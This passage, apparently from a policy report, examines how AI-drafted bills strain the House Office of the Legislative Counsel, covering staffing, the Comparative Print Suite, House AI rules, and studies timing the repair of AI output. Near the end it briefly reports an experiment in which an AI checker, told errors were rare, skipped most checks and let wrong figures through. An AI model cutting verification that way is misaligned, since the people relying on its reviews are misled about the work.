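The number of attorneys in the office has grown faster than the number of requests, which weakens the case that limited capacity is the main problem. The office had 61 attorneys in the first session of the last Congress and 78 in the first session of this one, an increase of 28 percent, while requests over the first 13 months rose by only 5.7 percent. Each attorney therefore had fewer requests on average, yet Politico's sources described an office that was struggling to keep up in August 2026.

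Training may account for this. Many of the new attorneys are still learning, and teaching them takes time from people who would otherwise be drafting. In that case, the strain should ease as the large group hired in fiscal 2025 finishes its two years of training by late 2027. If backlogs are just as long by then and requests have not jumped, the capacity view will look much weaker. Alternatively, the average request may now take longer, as one would expect if AI drafts are as troublesome as Politico's sources say. Longer bills or more complicated policies could have the same effect.

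Even if the office is short of lawyers, hiring more would shorten the wait for review but not the time it takes to check each AI draft. A draft that needs six hours of review will still need six hours with 90 attorneys in the office. The same is true of a lobbyist's draft. But a chatbot can produce a bill in minutes, and the office needs two years to train someone to review it, so the number of AI drafts could easily outgrow the staff's capacity to review them.

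New attorneys may also be less useful for AI drafts than for other work. A clinics bill can leave out tribal governments and still read well. A lawyer who has drafted health bills for 15 years may remember at once that tribes run clinics too, while a recruit might have to look up how the program works or might miss the omission. For mistakes like this, the relevant measure of capacity is the number of attorneys with at least ten years' service, about 33, which Congress cannot raise quickly however much it spends.

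Hiring more lawyers could still reduce the number of AI drafts, because an aide who has to wait weeks for a lawyer has a good reason to try Claude first, and might not bother if the office could answer in two days. The backlog would then be a cause of AI drafts as well as a reason they are hard to handle. This is a guess about aides' motives, and it does not apply to trade associations and other outside groups, which cannot ask the office for a draft.

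## The view that better tools and procedures can reduce the burden

Software might shorten the time it takes to check an AI draft, which hiring more attorneys would not do. Part of the checking is mechanical work: finding the law that the draft cites, confirming that it contains the words the draft would strike, and working out how the law would read afterward. The House already owns a program that does this. The office might cope with its current staff if aides ran the program before asking for help and if drafts that need no legal review bypassed the attorneys.

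### How the Comparative Print Suite works

Since 1929 the House's Ramseyer rule has required committees to show how each bill they approve would change current law. For a large bill, committee experts could spend weeks applying thousands of amendments to hundreds of statutes. The Comparative Print Suite, which the House released to its staff in October 2022, automates much of that work. In *Executing United States Bills into Law*, Mador-Haim and Hershowitz (2023) explain how they built the part that carries out the amendments.

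Amending language turned out to be repetitive enough for a computer to follow. In 28,014 bills from 2005 to 2018, they found 284,094 amending phrases, and 130 words covered 97.3 percent of them. They gave each word a fixed meaning and wrote a grammar that translates an amendment into commands. For the dollar figure in the rural clinics bill, the commands would look roughly like this:

```
select law("Rural Clinic Grants Act of 1994"): section("5"): subsection("(a)");
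strike search("$50,000"); insert "$75,000";
```

The program finds the amendment by searching for a phrase such as "is amended". It uses the words before that phrase to locate the text to change and the words after it to determine the change. Then it fetches the current text from a database of federal law, makes the change, and saves the result as a separate version. The aide can then read section 5 with the new figure in place.

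Any of these steps can fail, and a failure produces a message instead of a guess. If section 5 no longer contained "$50,000", the search would find nothing and the amendment would stop there. If "$50,000" appeared twice in subsection (a), the program would issue a warning or an error, because drafters who want to change every instance write "each place it appears". The Next Web reported that Ari Hershowitz, one of the tool's developers, told Politico, "There's no hallucinations". Hershowitz has an interest in promoting the tool, but its design supports his claim.

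Hershowitz also called the suite the first AI tool in the House, using "AI" to cover more than chatbots. A chatbot writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. If asked to show section 5 as amended, it might produce a convincing section with $75,000 in it, even if the real section never said $50,000. Looking up the statute first makes this mistake less likely, but nothing in how a chatbot generates text forces it to stop when the amendment doesn't match the statute.

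The suite achieves this reliability by leaving many amendments incomplete. When Mador-Haim and Hershowitz ran it on 194,151 amendments from the 117th Congress (2021–2022), it translated 94.5 percent of them into commands but completed only 69 percent. About 12 percent of the total failed because the program could not find the cited law, mostly because the database was missing some laws. Another 11 percent failed because the text did not match the amendment, which could mean a typo in the bill or a fault in the data.

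An aide therefore cannot conclude from an error message that the draft is wrong. A chatbot's citation to a law that does not exist would produce the same kind of message as a correct citation to an obscure statute missing from the database. Someone still has to look up the citation, though it helps to know which three amendments out of ten to check. The completion rate may have risen since 2023. The House Office of the Clerk (2024), which runs the suite with the Office of the Legislative Counsel, reported that it was still improving the language processing.

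A clean result is also easy to misread. If a definition of "State" left out tribal governments, the program would give no warning, because it only has to add the new words at the end of section 5. Improving the grammar will not catch that kind of mistake.

### Who can run the check

All House staff can use the suite to compare two versions of a bill, but they must take an online course before they can use it to see how a draft would change current law. According to the House Office of the Clerk, 400 House staff had this advanced access in September 2024, including people in the Clerk's office and other support offices. The House has more than 10,000 staff, so most aides who might paste in a chatbot's bill probably couldn't run the most useful check on it. All 90 people then in the Office of the Legislative Counsel had a special edition that gives them new features early.

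The course is an obvious place to start, because it takes an aide little time and needs no new software. The suite relies on the structured file format of House bills to find where an amendment begins and ends, so plain text copied from a chatbot may need formatting before the suite can handle it well.

Outside groups cannot use the suite, which is on an internal House site. The American Governance Institute (2026) included making the project public among its proposals for the fiscal 2027 spending bill. Public access could matter more than wider access inside the House, since Politico's sources blamed outside organizations for some of the AI drafts. A trade association could run its draft through the suite, give the errors to a chatbot and repeat until none remained. The lawyer would then receive a draft with fewer broken amendments, but it might also look more trustworthy than it was, because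 the policy choices would still be unexamined.

The suite also needs upkeep. In April 2025 Burke told appropriators that the office and the Clerk were converting United States Code files so that the suite could keep using them after the Office of the Law Revision Counsel changed the format.

### Whether the office can use commercial AI

The office's lawyers might repair AI drafts faster with their own AI, but accounts of what they may use seem to conflict. Charlotte Lee of Granicus, a company that sells software to governments, helped design the Comparative Print Suite. In August 2026 she told Politico that members and interest groups could write with AI while legislative counsel "themselves can't use [commercially available] AI", according to The Next Web. Yet Burke testified in March that a group of the office's staff was evaluating Microsoft Copilot, a commercial product, with the House's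 authorization.

Burke's and Lee's statements can both be true. Burke described a trial meant to save time on tasks such as legal research. Lee was contrasting people who use AI to write bills with the lawyers who then have to work on those bills without it. Most likely, lawyers in the evaluation group could use Copilot to look for related statutes while the office kept commercial AI out of its ordinary work on clients' drafts, but neither Burke nor Lee stated the office's rule.

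Lee's remark probably does not describe House policy in general. In June 2026 the House released a secure AI chatbot to all House staff, according to the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026), and the office's lawyers are House staff. If they still could not use commercial AI two months later, the obstacle was probably the office's own caution. The office has good reason to be cautious, because its charter puts a client's draft under the attorney-client relationship. Even a tool that is safe for press releases may not be secure enough for a bill that a member wants to keep secret for now.

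If AI would help, caution means the lawyers go without that help. A lawyer could ask a model to list every defined term in a 200-page draft and every place where the draft uses it inconsistently, then check the list. That might save hours, or the checking might take up the time saved. The Copilot evaluation could help show which is true if the group tests Copilot on real drafts as well as on research.

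### The House's rules on AI

House policy on staff use of AI has changed quickly. In 2024 the House banned staff from using Copilot, and in September 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson announced its arrival, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). A general AI policy took effect between these two events, on August 28, 2024, ExecutiveGov reported. Under it, the Chief Administrative Officer assesses AI tools and the Committee on House Administration approves them for particular uses. The committee announced the policy on September 19, 2024, and described it in *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024) as a foundation to build on as AI evolved.

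The rules that the House adopted for the Congress beginning in January 2025 called for more "AI-driven tools" to support efficient drafting, analysis and comparison of legislative texts, according to POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules*. Because the rules encouraged AI in lawmaking, an aide who asks a chatbot to draft a bill is not obviously defying the House.

The main limit in current guidance, which The Washington Post described in an August 2026 article for The Philadelphia Inquirer, is the ban on using AI to finalize legislation. The guidance also bars deepfakes and personnel decisions by AI. Someone who breaks the rules can lose access to AI tools or their job, and in theory can face a fine or prison. But "finalizing" is vague when a bill may go through several drafts. If an aide skims a chatbot's text and chooses the formatting-only track, that skim might be the only time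 a person reads the bill before it is introduced.

Individual offices can set stricter rules, and an office that wants Copilot is supposed to have a written policy. *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template for such policies, forbids staff to let AI replace human judgment on policy positions. A strict reading would cover the definition of "State" in the clinics bill, since it determines whether tribal governments can receive money, but few aides would recognize a definition as a policy position without being taught to.

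A POPVOX Foundation trainer told AEI, a Washington think tank, that staff were confused about suitable uses of AI tools because the technology offices had approved them without providing much training. Approval also differed between the chambers, with Claude allowed in the House but not in the Senate. In the first half of 2026, the House's AI Center helped teach a new class called "AI and Legislative Writing", according to the House Chief Administrative Officer. If the class covers the questions in the Legislative Counsel's drafting guide, it could help the office's lawyers more than general lessons on prompting would.

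Staff may soon build tools for this themselves. On July 28, 2026, the House opened a program that gives them technical mentors and a secure space for custom applications (Committee on House Administration, *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline*, 2026). One useful project would be a chatbot that asks the office's standard questions about scope, enforcement and timing, and produces a list of decisions instead of a bill. Also on July 28, the subcommittee's chair, Stephanie Bice, requested money for Mia, a House-wide AI agent that would connect to House data sources (Committee on House Administration, *Chairwoman Bice Requests Funding for House AI Agent*, 2026).

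### Changes to how the office handles requests

The office has also tried to change which work reaches its lawyers. In April 2025, Burke told appropriators about several changes, but the stated problem then was backlogs in general, not AI drafts.

The formatting-only track is the most far-reaching proposal because it removes legal review altogether. Burke reasoned that legislative proposals serve "a variety of legitimate goals". A member who introduces a bill to draw attention to rural clinics may not expect it to pass or care whether it amends the right subsection. The track also gives the Clerk and the Government Publishing Office cleaner files to process. But once the House prints a bill from this track, it looks like any other, and a colleague may copy its text into a larger bill two years later. A lawyer may then have to find any mistake during a committee markup, when time is short.

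The formatting-only track is especially risky for AI drafts because the client decides whether to have a review, and an aide who can't see what is wrong with a chatbot's bill has little reason to ask for one. The office could reduce this risk with little effort by running each text through the Comparative Print Suite and returning any error messages to the client. The policy choices would still be unchecked, but the client would learn of errors such as a reference to "$50,000" in section 5 when that section no longer contains those words.

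The track is part of a broader effort to sort requests faster. Burke said the office can process a request more efficiently the sooner it knows how much review the client wants. Early sorting keeps a lawyer from starting a close legal analysis that the client never asked for, though the client may still choose the wrong level of review. The sorting Burke described is based on the level of review, not on how the client produced the text. The office could also ask at that point whether AI wrote any of the draft. The lawyer would then know to check the citations and definitions first, and the office would start to build a count of AI drafts, which nobody has now. Some clients would hide their use of AI, particularly if they thought disclosing it would delay their requests.

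Burke also hoped to set up a "floater team" of two or three attorneys whom the office could reassign every week. If the health finance team were busy with a markup, for example, the floaters could draft bills that other members were waiting to introduce. This would reduce the wait but not the amount of work. It would also give more drafts to lawyers who know less about the subject, as already happens with the defense bill. As of April 2025, Burke would not start the team until the office had filled its most urgent vacancies.

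The least developed idea is a portal. The office and the Clerk were taking part in a study of how to help lawyers and clients work together during drafting, possibly through new software, and Burke was waiting for its plan and funding recommendations. A portal could replace some of the emailing of versions back and forth and require clients to answer basic questions before uploading any text. A badly designed one would make it easier to submit a bill drafted by a chatbot without first talking to a lawyer.

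If Politico's sources are right, these changes had not ended the strain by August 2026. That is weak evidence against them, because Burke gave no figure for how many clients had chosen the formatting-only track, and the floater team and the portal were still plans when Burke described them.

### Specialized drafting tools

A tool built for legislation might cause less trouble than a general chatbot. The Republican Study Committee's Byrd Bot is the most prominent attempt in the House. It is easier to test than most AI drafting because its text has to satisfy one specific rule. Someone could give it provisions from past reconciliation bills and compare its answers with the Senate parliamentarian's advice. Passing that test would not make its text ready to enact, because a provision can affect the budget, as the Byrd Rule requires, and still amend the wrong section of law.

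Companies also sell such tools. FiscalNote markets PolicyNote, a platform that tracks legislation, helps draft bills and forecasts their chances of passing, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write the state's laws* (2026). FiscalNote lists federal, state and local agencies among its clients. Its marketing cannot establish whether drafting lawyers would rather receive PolicyNote's output than ChatGPT's.

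The Congressional Research Service may produce more useful evidence. In fiscal 2027, it plans to work with the Library of Congress's technology office to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot, FedScoop reported. The service does research and analysis, so its results will be of limited use in judging how well the models write amending language. But congressional aides have access to the same models, and a comparison by people who know legislation would be better evidence than the anecdotes that now dominate the debate.

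### Paying for tests and training

Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, who previously worked for the Committee on House Administration, proposed the most detailed funding plan. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) asked House appropriators for $2.15 million in three parts.

The largest part, $1 million, would create an independent office with six staff to train members and aides. Wilson said staff at every training session reported feeling behind and unsure of what the rules allowed. The POPVOX Foundation provides such training, so it is not a neutral judge of the need, but the Post's interviews with staff also suggest a need for it. Better-trained aides might send fewer careless drafts, but they might also become more confident about drafting with AI and send more drafts.

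Another $650,000 would let eight support agencies try AI tools for a year, with $50,000 for the office. Each agency would have to compare at least two products, and the staff who do the substantive work would lead the trials instead of the technology staff. This suits the office well because its lawyers could have two models draft bills from old requests and compare the results with the bills the office actually produced. The $50,000 is about a quarter of one percent of the office's fiscal 2027 budget request, so money is a minor obstacle. Experienced attorneys' time is scarcer, and they would have to judge the results while also training recruits.

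The remaining $500,000 would speed up security reviews of new technology. Wilson said that approval often takes more than a year and that some submissions never receive a formal answer. She proposed a faster route for low-risk tools, such as small updates to products the House has already approved. AI models improve so quickly that a year's delay can leave staff with a much weaker tool than they can use at home. Other House staff could start using newly approved tools at once, but the office's lawyers would also need the office's permission.

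Wilson also criticized the standard that Congress applies to AI. The acting Librarian of Congress had told appropriators that the Congressional Research Service could not risk a single hallucination or bad citation. Wilson replied that no AI system can meet a threshold of "100 percent accuracy or nothing" and that insisting on it leaves expensive systems unused.

Wilson's argument is right about some bill-drafting errors but not others. A lawyer may need only a few minutes to fix a false citation if the Comparative Print Suite flags it, but a definition that excludes tribal clinics could go unnoticed until the agency turns down its first application. A model that makes ten flagged citation errors may therefore be more useful to the office than one that makes a single unnoticed definition error, and a test that only counts errors could rank the less useful model higher.

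Advocates of better tools disagree about who should build them. Wilson urged appropriators not to pay for custom AI models through multi-year contracts, because commercial models would overtake them before delivery. Daniel Schuman wants Congress to develop its own. The Comparative Print Suite supports Schuman's position to some extent, since it took years to build and does something that a general chatbot can't be relied on to do. But it depends on a fixed grammar and a database of federal law, which don't go out of date as fast as a language model.

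### Keeping people responsible

Members who oversee House operations have mostly insisted that people remain in charge. Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the Committee on House Administration, told Politico that AI "cannot replace the skilled and dedicated professionals" in the office, according to The Next Web. At a June 2026 hearing, he was unsure that using AI to develop legislation quickly was "good, necessarily", but said "that's the world we're living in", FedScoop reported.

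If members and their staff are responsible for their bills, as Norma Torres believes, an aide should be able to explain every definition in a draft before a lawyer sees it. The House has no obvious way to ensure this, but individual offices do. The Post reported that Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff must take AI training and may not use AI to generate final products such as floor speeches, and that her office carries out unannounced spot checks. A House member could do the same with bills by picking a draft at random and asking the aide why it defines "State" as it does.

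A duty to disclose AI use would be a lighter requirement. In April 2024 the Committee on House Administration listed disclosure among its early guardrails for AI, saying there should be "considerations for disclosing" AI's part in legislative drafting. The restrictions the Post described two years later did not include such a duty. The duty would be hard to word, because if it covered spelling corrections and searches, almost every draft would soon be labeled and lawyers would learn to ignore the label. A narrower rule could cover only drafts in which AI chose the operative words, but an aide who has revised a chatbot's text five times may not know whether the rule still applies.

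California may soon debate the same distinction as a constitutional question. Maggy Krell, a Democratic state assemblymember, told NPR that she would introduce a state constitutional amendment on December 7, 2026, to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Krell said legislators could still use AI for research and analysis, and she did not propose an outright ban on AI drafting, though NPR's headline suggested one. The amendment would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers and then voter approval, and it would not bind Congress.

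Under Krell's plan, a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human judgment in making it. She did not explain who would decide this or how. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a rule needs to be precise about what legislators cannot use and who cannot use it. The rule would be hard to apply to the rural clinics bill, for example. If a chatbot defined "State" and the legislator read the definition and thought it looked fine, a person approved the words, but it isn't clear that anyone decided to leave out the tribes.

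The same could happen without AI. Legal experts told NPR that legislators often adopt lobbyists' text with few or no changes. A rule aimed only at AI would void a bill that a member took unread from a chatbot but allow the same bill if the member took it unread from a trade association.

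## Whether fixing a draft takes longer than writing one

A lawyer who receives an AI draft has to check it, find out what the client wanted and rewrite whatever is wrong, while one who receives only an idea has to settle the policy and write the text. The adviser who spoke to Politico said fixing a draft takes longer. Nobody outside the office has timed its lawyers, but the mistakes Politico's sources described give some idea of what takes up their time, and researchers have timed other people working with AI output.

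### The mistakes and what it takes to repair them

Wade Ballou's example was the choice among a tax credit, deduction, exclusion and grant. A deduction lowers the income on which a taxpayer owes tax, while a credit lowers the tax itself. An exclusion keeps money from counting as income at all. A grant is a payment from an agency, whatever the recipient owes. For a clinic company that pays the 21 percent federal corporate rate, a $10,000 deduction is worth $2,100 and a $10,000 credit is worth up to $10,000. To a nonprofit clinic that owes no income tax, only the grant is worth anything. (Congress can make a credit refundable, so that it pays out even to someone who owes no tax. That is one more decision for the client.)

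A draft can use the wrong policy tool without containing a faulty sentence. If a chatbot drafts a tax credit for rural clinics, it may amend the right part of the tax code in perfect form, and proofreading will find no errors. The lawyer still has to ask which clinics the member wants to help and whether they owe tax. If they are nonprofits, the lawyer can keep very little of the draft. A credit works through tax returns, whereas a grant program needs an agency to run it, an application process, conditions on spending and a way to recover misspent money. The new text belongs in a different statute, and a different lawyer might have to write it. Almost all the time spent reading the credit is then wasted.

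A definition that covers too much or too little, such as a "State" that leaves out Washington, DC, and tribal nations, can be short and still take a long time to check. The Congressional Research Service notes that a defined term keeps its defined meaning wherever the definition applies, even when that differs from everyday usage. The lawyer therefore has to read every provision that uses the word, see whether the act being amended already defines it, and ask the client who is supposed to benefit. Adding DC takes only a few words, but adding tribal governments could take an afternoon if another subsection divides the money by state population or requires a governor's signature on the application. The guide by the House Office of the Legislative Counsel includes a less obvious example, which is whether a policy on "Federal funds" also covers federal loan guarantees. An aide who has never come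 across that question won't know to ask a chatbot about it.

Some flaws in definitions are only habits of wording. The guide calls "includes, but is not limited to" redundant, because "includes" already leaves a list open. It also warns that if a draft uses the longer phrase in some places, readers could infer a limit where "includes" appears alone. The phrase is common in contracts, so a chatbot could easily produce it. A lawyer can delete each instance in seconds but has to search the whole draft for them.

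Wrong citations are the best-known mistake. Politico's sources complained of AI bills that cite the wrong sections of existing statutes or sections that do not exist, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. lawmakers increasingly use AI to write legislative proposals*. Ari Hershowitz told Politico that wrong references were "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system", The Next Web reported.

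An invented section is the easiest error to catch, because the lawyer looks it up and finds nothing. A real but irrelevant section takes longer, because someone has to read it to see that it is wrong. A misquotation is slower still if the lawyer has to compare the wording line by line, though software such as the Comparative Print Suite can do part of this. A citation can also be wrong by a single word. The Federal Civil Penalties Inflation Adjustment Act of 1990 appears in the Code as a note to section 2461 of title 28, so a citation that omits "note" points to a different provision.

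Most of these repairs take minutes once the lawyer knows which provision the draft needed, but sometimes no such provision exists. Suppose an AI draft gives money to "clinics certified under section 9" of a hypothetical Rural Clinic Grants Act, but the act has no section 9 because it never set up any certification. Deleting the citation would leave the bill without a rule for who qualifies. The lawyer has to discuss policy with the client, who must decide whether to create a certification program, who would run it and what a clinic must show.

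### Choices that nobody made

An aide's rough notes usually show what hasn't been decided. A lawyer who reads "money for clinics, HHS?, start date TBD" knows to ask about the agency and the start date. A chatbot asked for a bill will generally fill in both, and the lawyer can't tell from the text whether the member chose October 1 or the chatbot supplied it. The lawyer then has to ask about everything or guess which words matter to the client.

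AI models also do worse when they have to guess what someone wants. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study of AI models on professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) shortened the instructions for some tasks to an average of 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5's work got worse, mainly because it struggled to figure out the missing context. A prompt such as "write a bill to help rural clinics" probably supplies far less context than even the shortened instructions did.

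Good prose can make these guesses harder to notice. For *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), Hazra, Majumder and colleagues paid people with relevant expertise to edit scientific abstracts until they were fit to submit. Some abstracts were written by people and some by AI, and only half of the editors were told which. Editors who did not know the source changed the AI abstracts less than the human ones, often because they found the AI ones more readable. Editors with PhDs changed the AI text more than the others did, which suggests that an experienced lawyer would be less likely to overlook problems in a readable draft. Reviewers accepted the edited abstracts at similar rates whatever their source, so the lighter editing seems to have done no harm. But readability is much of what makes an abstract good, which isn't true of a bill.

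AI drafts may also open with clauses on the bill's purposes and findings. The office discourages purpose clauses that merely summarize a bill, because any difference between the summary and the operative text may be interpreted in ways that are hard to predict. Such a clause gives the lawyer more to check and adds nothing to the law. When a client wants findings, though, the office's guide says to send a draft. AI could save everyone time in drafting them, since an aide can judge a paragraph about clinic closures as well as a lawyer can.

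### When a draft costs more than a blank page

Let *C* be the time the lawyer spends checking a supplied draft, *I* the time spent recovering the client's intent, and *R* the time spent rewriting. Without a draft, the lawyer spends *P* on settling the policy and *W* on writing. The draft costs the office more time than it saves when

> *C* + *I* + *R* > *P* + *W*

If the conversation with the client takes equally long either way, *I* and *P* cancel out. The draft then wastes time when checking it takes longer than the writing it saves (*C* > *W* − *R*).

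People who build financial models face the same question. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) adds up the time for prompting the AI, understanding its rough spreadsheet and reworking it, and compares the total with the time for building the spreadsheet from scratch. One person might do all of that work and could stop using AI if it didn't save time. In the House, the aide saves time but the lawyer has more work. Some of the time that seems saved is what Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls "moved time". An AI draft could even save the House time overall while adding to the office's workload, for example if an aide saved five hours and the lawyer lost two. The adviser's claim covers only the office's time.

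The table shows how the sum might work for one bill. All of the hours are invented.

| How the request arrives | Checking | Policy questions | Writing or rewriting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an idea | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| With a poor AI draft | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| With a good AI draft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The poor draft saves the lawyer one hour of writing but takes three hours to check. Fixing it would take the same time as writing a new one if either the checking or the rewriting took only one hour.

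The good draft needs only an hour of policy discussion because the aide settled most of the questions beforehand. A list of the same decisions would also have saved time, cutting drafting from scratch from six hours to five. The good draft takes two hours less than that, but only because the lawyer checks it in one hour. A lawyer who cannot tell whether a draft is good has to check it as carefully as a poor one, which takes three hours. The good draft then takes five hours in total, the same as drafting from the list.

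The time a lawyer spends checking a draft is therefore the most important assumption, and it depends on trust as well as the draft's quality. An aide could save the lawyer hours, without improving the draft, by marking which words the member chose and saying that a chatbot supplied the rest.

If a poor AI draft takes eight hours in total and a good one takes three, AI drafts would take longer on average than drafting from scratch only if over 60 percent of them were poor. If half were poor, the average would be 5.5 hours and the office would save a little time, even though half the drafts would frustrate its lawyers.

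A lawyer can also throw a bad draft away. If it takes half an hour to see that the rural clinics bill should create a grant instead of a credit, starting over brings the total to 6.5 hours instead of eight. The adviser's claim would still be true of that bill, but the loss would be small. The loss is large only if the lawyer keeps working on a bad draft, perhaps because the client is attached to the wording, an outside group has negotiated it with several offices, or the lawyer doesn't discover the real problem until the third hour.

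### What researchers have measured

The best-known trial of AI with experienced workers found that it slowed them down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen software developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent).

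Repairing AI output was part of the reason for the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. In the screen recordings that METR analyzed, they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output. They said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. AI also slowed them more on tasks they knew well.

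AI could have sped up most of the tasks even though it slowed the developers on average. Each task was done only once, with AI or without, so no one can know how long it would have taken the other way. When Lijo reanalyzed the figures, they were consistent with AI having helped on as few as 3 percent of the tasks or as many as 82 percent. The 19 percent slowdown is roughly the effect on a typical task, while the developers' total hours rose by about 24 percent. For the office, total hours would be the more useful figure, because one 300-page AI draft could add more work than dozens of short ones save.

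Unlike its original trial, METR's later experiment measured time savings from AI. The experiment began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the original trial and 4 percent less for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because many developers would not take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without it.

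Even in the later data, the benefit depended on the task. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimated a 6 percent speedup overall but 12 percent on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the developers had some idea in advance of where AI would help. Aides might develop a similar sense for bills, but only if someone told them how their drafts had turned out.

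*GDPval* estimates that trying an AI first saves time only if the model is good enough. For its 220 publicly released tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long it would take to try the AI once, review the result, and redo the whole task if the result was worse than the expert's own. GPT-4o beat the expert 12.5 percent of the time, so this procedure would take about 464 minutes, an hour more than working without AI. GPT-5 won 39 percent of the time, which cuts the total to about 360 minutes. Because review takes 27 percent as long as the task, the AI has to win roughly 27 percent of the time to break even.

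These figures are calculated, and nobody timed an expert going through the whole procedure. They may understate the time AI saves, since graders most often rated GPT-5's losing work "acceptable but subpar", and an expert would not redo all of it from scratch. Lijo found that GPT-5 could make the work 1.1 to 3.6 times as fast, depending on how much repair the failures need. The higher figure counts only review time.

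Two studies of audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen, are closer to the lawyer's situation because the editors received drafts they had not asked for. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 beginners described short videos. On the easier videos, they took an average of 38 minutes from scratch, 30 minutes with a poor AI draft and 14 minutes with a good one. The main difference between the drafts was that the AI received only a bare request to describe the scene for the poor ones, but professional guidelines and the context of the video for the good ones.

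Even the poor drafts saved time, which counts against the adviser's claim, although the eight-minute gain is statistically weak. Expert lawyers may benefit less. Beginners are slow at writing from scratch, so almost any draft helps them. They also left some subtle inaccuracies in place, so they saved some of the time by not doing checks they should have done. A professional who looked at samples thought the poor drafts, especially the one for a neuroscience video, would probably have to be deleted entirely. Do and colleagues cite research on translation in which editing bad machine output sometimes took more effort than translating from scratch.

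*DescribePro* (2025) found that editors spent slightly longer on AI drafts than on human ones (about 24 minutes versus 21), even though they made far fewer changes to the AI drafts. The number of changes a lawyer makes would therefore be a poor measure of the work. The result also fits Warren Burke's remark to appropriators that outside text can take longer to review, whether a human or a computer wrote it.

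### Why checking does not disappear as models improve

Better models make fewer mistakes, but somebody still has to look for the ones that remain. Lijo offers a simple model of how long a sensible checker should spend. Suppose that a share *q* of drafts contain a serious mistake, that finding one takes *t* minutes on average, that repairing it takes *r* minutes, and that missing it costs *c* minutes of somebody's time later. The best checking time is then

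> *t* × ln(*q* / *q*₀), where *q*₀ = *t* / (*c* − *r*)

and it is zero when *q* is below *q*₀. Take some invented figures for bills: 30 minutes to find a mistake, an hour to repair it, and 100 hours of later work if it slips through. If half of all drafts contain a serious mistake, the lawyer should check each one for about 138 minutes. If a better model cuts that share to 5 percent, checking should still take 69 minutes. A tenfold improvement in the drafts therefore only halves the checking. The lawyer can stop checking once fewer than about one draft in 200 is wrong.

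Showing that AI drafts had become that good would take about 590 carefully checked drafts in a row without a serious mistake. The office handles enough requests to collect that many, but clients rarely say which drafts came from AI, and the count might have to start over with each new model. The formula also assumes that a draft has at most one serious mistake, which is optimistic for a long bill.

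A checker who trusts the drafts too much will look efficient while missing mistakes. In an experiment, Lijo had an AI model check short financial briefs, 30 percent of which contained a wrong figure. The model let no wrong figures through when it was told the true rate, but when it was told the rate was 3 percent, it skipped most of the checking and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the briefs. People may behave differently, but any study that times the office's lawyers would need to count the mistakes they miss as well as the hours they spend.

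In the same experiment, a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. In a separate comparison, the AI reviewer checked every line of 20 of the model's drafts and corrected nothing. The task was copying figures out of company filings, which is much simpler than drafting a bill, and each figure had one right answer that the reviewer could look up.

The most similar test in Congress, the Congressional Research Service's trial of AI bill summaries, had a far worse result, with a pass rate below 3 percent. FedScoop reported that the trial covered six models and about 1,000 bills over two years. If staff had to rewrite every failed summary from scratch, the AI would save time only if reviewing a summary took less than 3 percent as long as writing one. Some failures may have needed only small repairs, however. Some of the models were also probably well out of date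 by the end of the two years.

### How far these results apply to bills

The office's senior attorneys resemble the developers in METR's first trial, who knew their projects so well that AI helped them little. A lawyer who has amended the same health statute for 15 years may write a new subsection faster than they can check somebody else's. A new attorney writes more slowly and might gain more from a draft, but would also be more likely to miss its mistakes.

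These studies are weakest at measuring the work of recovering the client's intent. METR's developers chose their own tasks and wrote their own prompts, and the *GDPval* reviewers had full written instructions to compare with the AI's work. A lawyer may have only the draft and a two-line email, and the member who could answer questions is busy. Reviewing a bill could therefore take a larger share of the drafting time than the 27 percent in *GDPval*. If it took 60 percent, trying the AI first would save time only if more than 60 percent of its drafts were acceptable.

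Software developers can also run their code to see whether it works. Lawyers can check amending language in a similar way with the Comparative Print Suite, but they can't use a program to find out whether the member wanted tribal clinics to receive grants.

People's impressions of how long work took are a poor substitute for measurement. After METR's first trial, the developers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster, although it had made them 19 percent slower. The developers overestimated AI's benefit, so their error gives no reason to think that the adviser exaggerated the time lost. But it shows that experts can be wrong even about whether AI sped up or slowed down work they have just done.

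### What the claim can mean

The adviser's claim is almost certainly true of some bills. A draft that creates a tax credit for clinics that owe no tax will take more of the lawyer's time than an email would have, as will any other draft the lawyer reads and then throws away. The claim may also be true of the average AI draft, but no one has measured that. The developers in METR's first trial lost time on average, but the beginners who edited audio descriptions saved time even with poor drafts.

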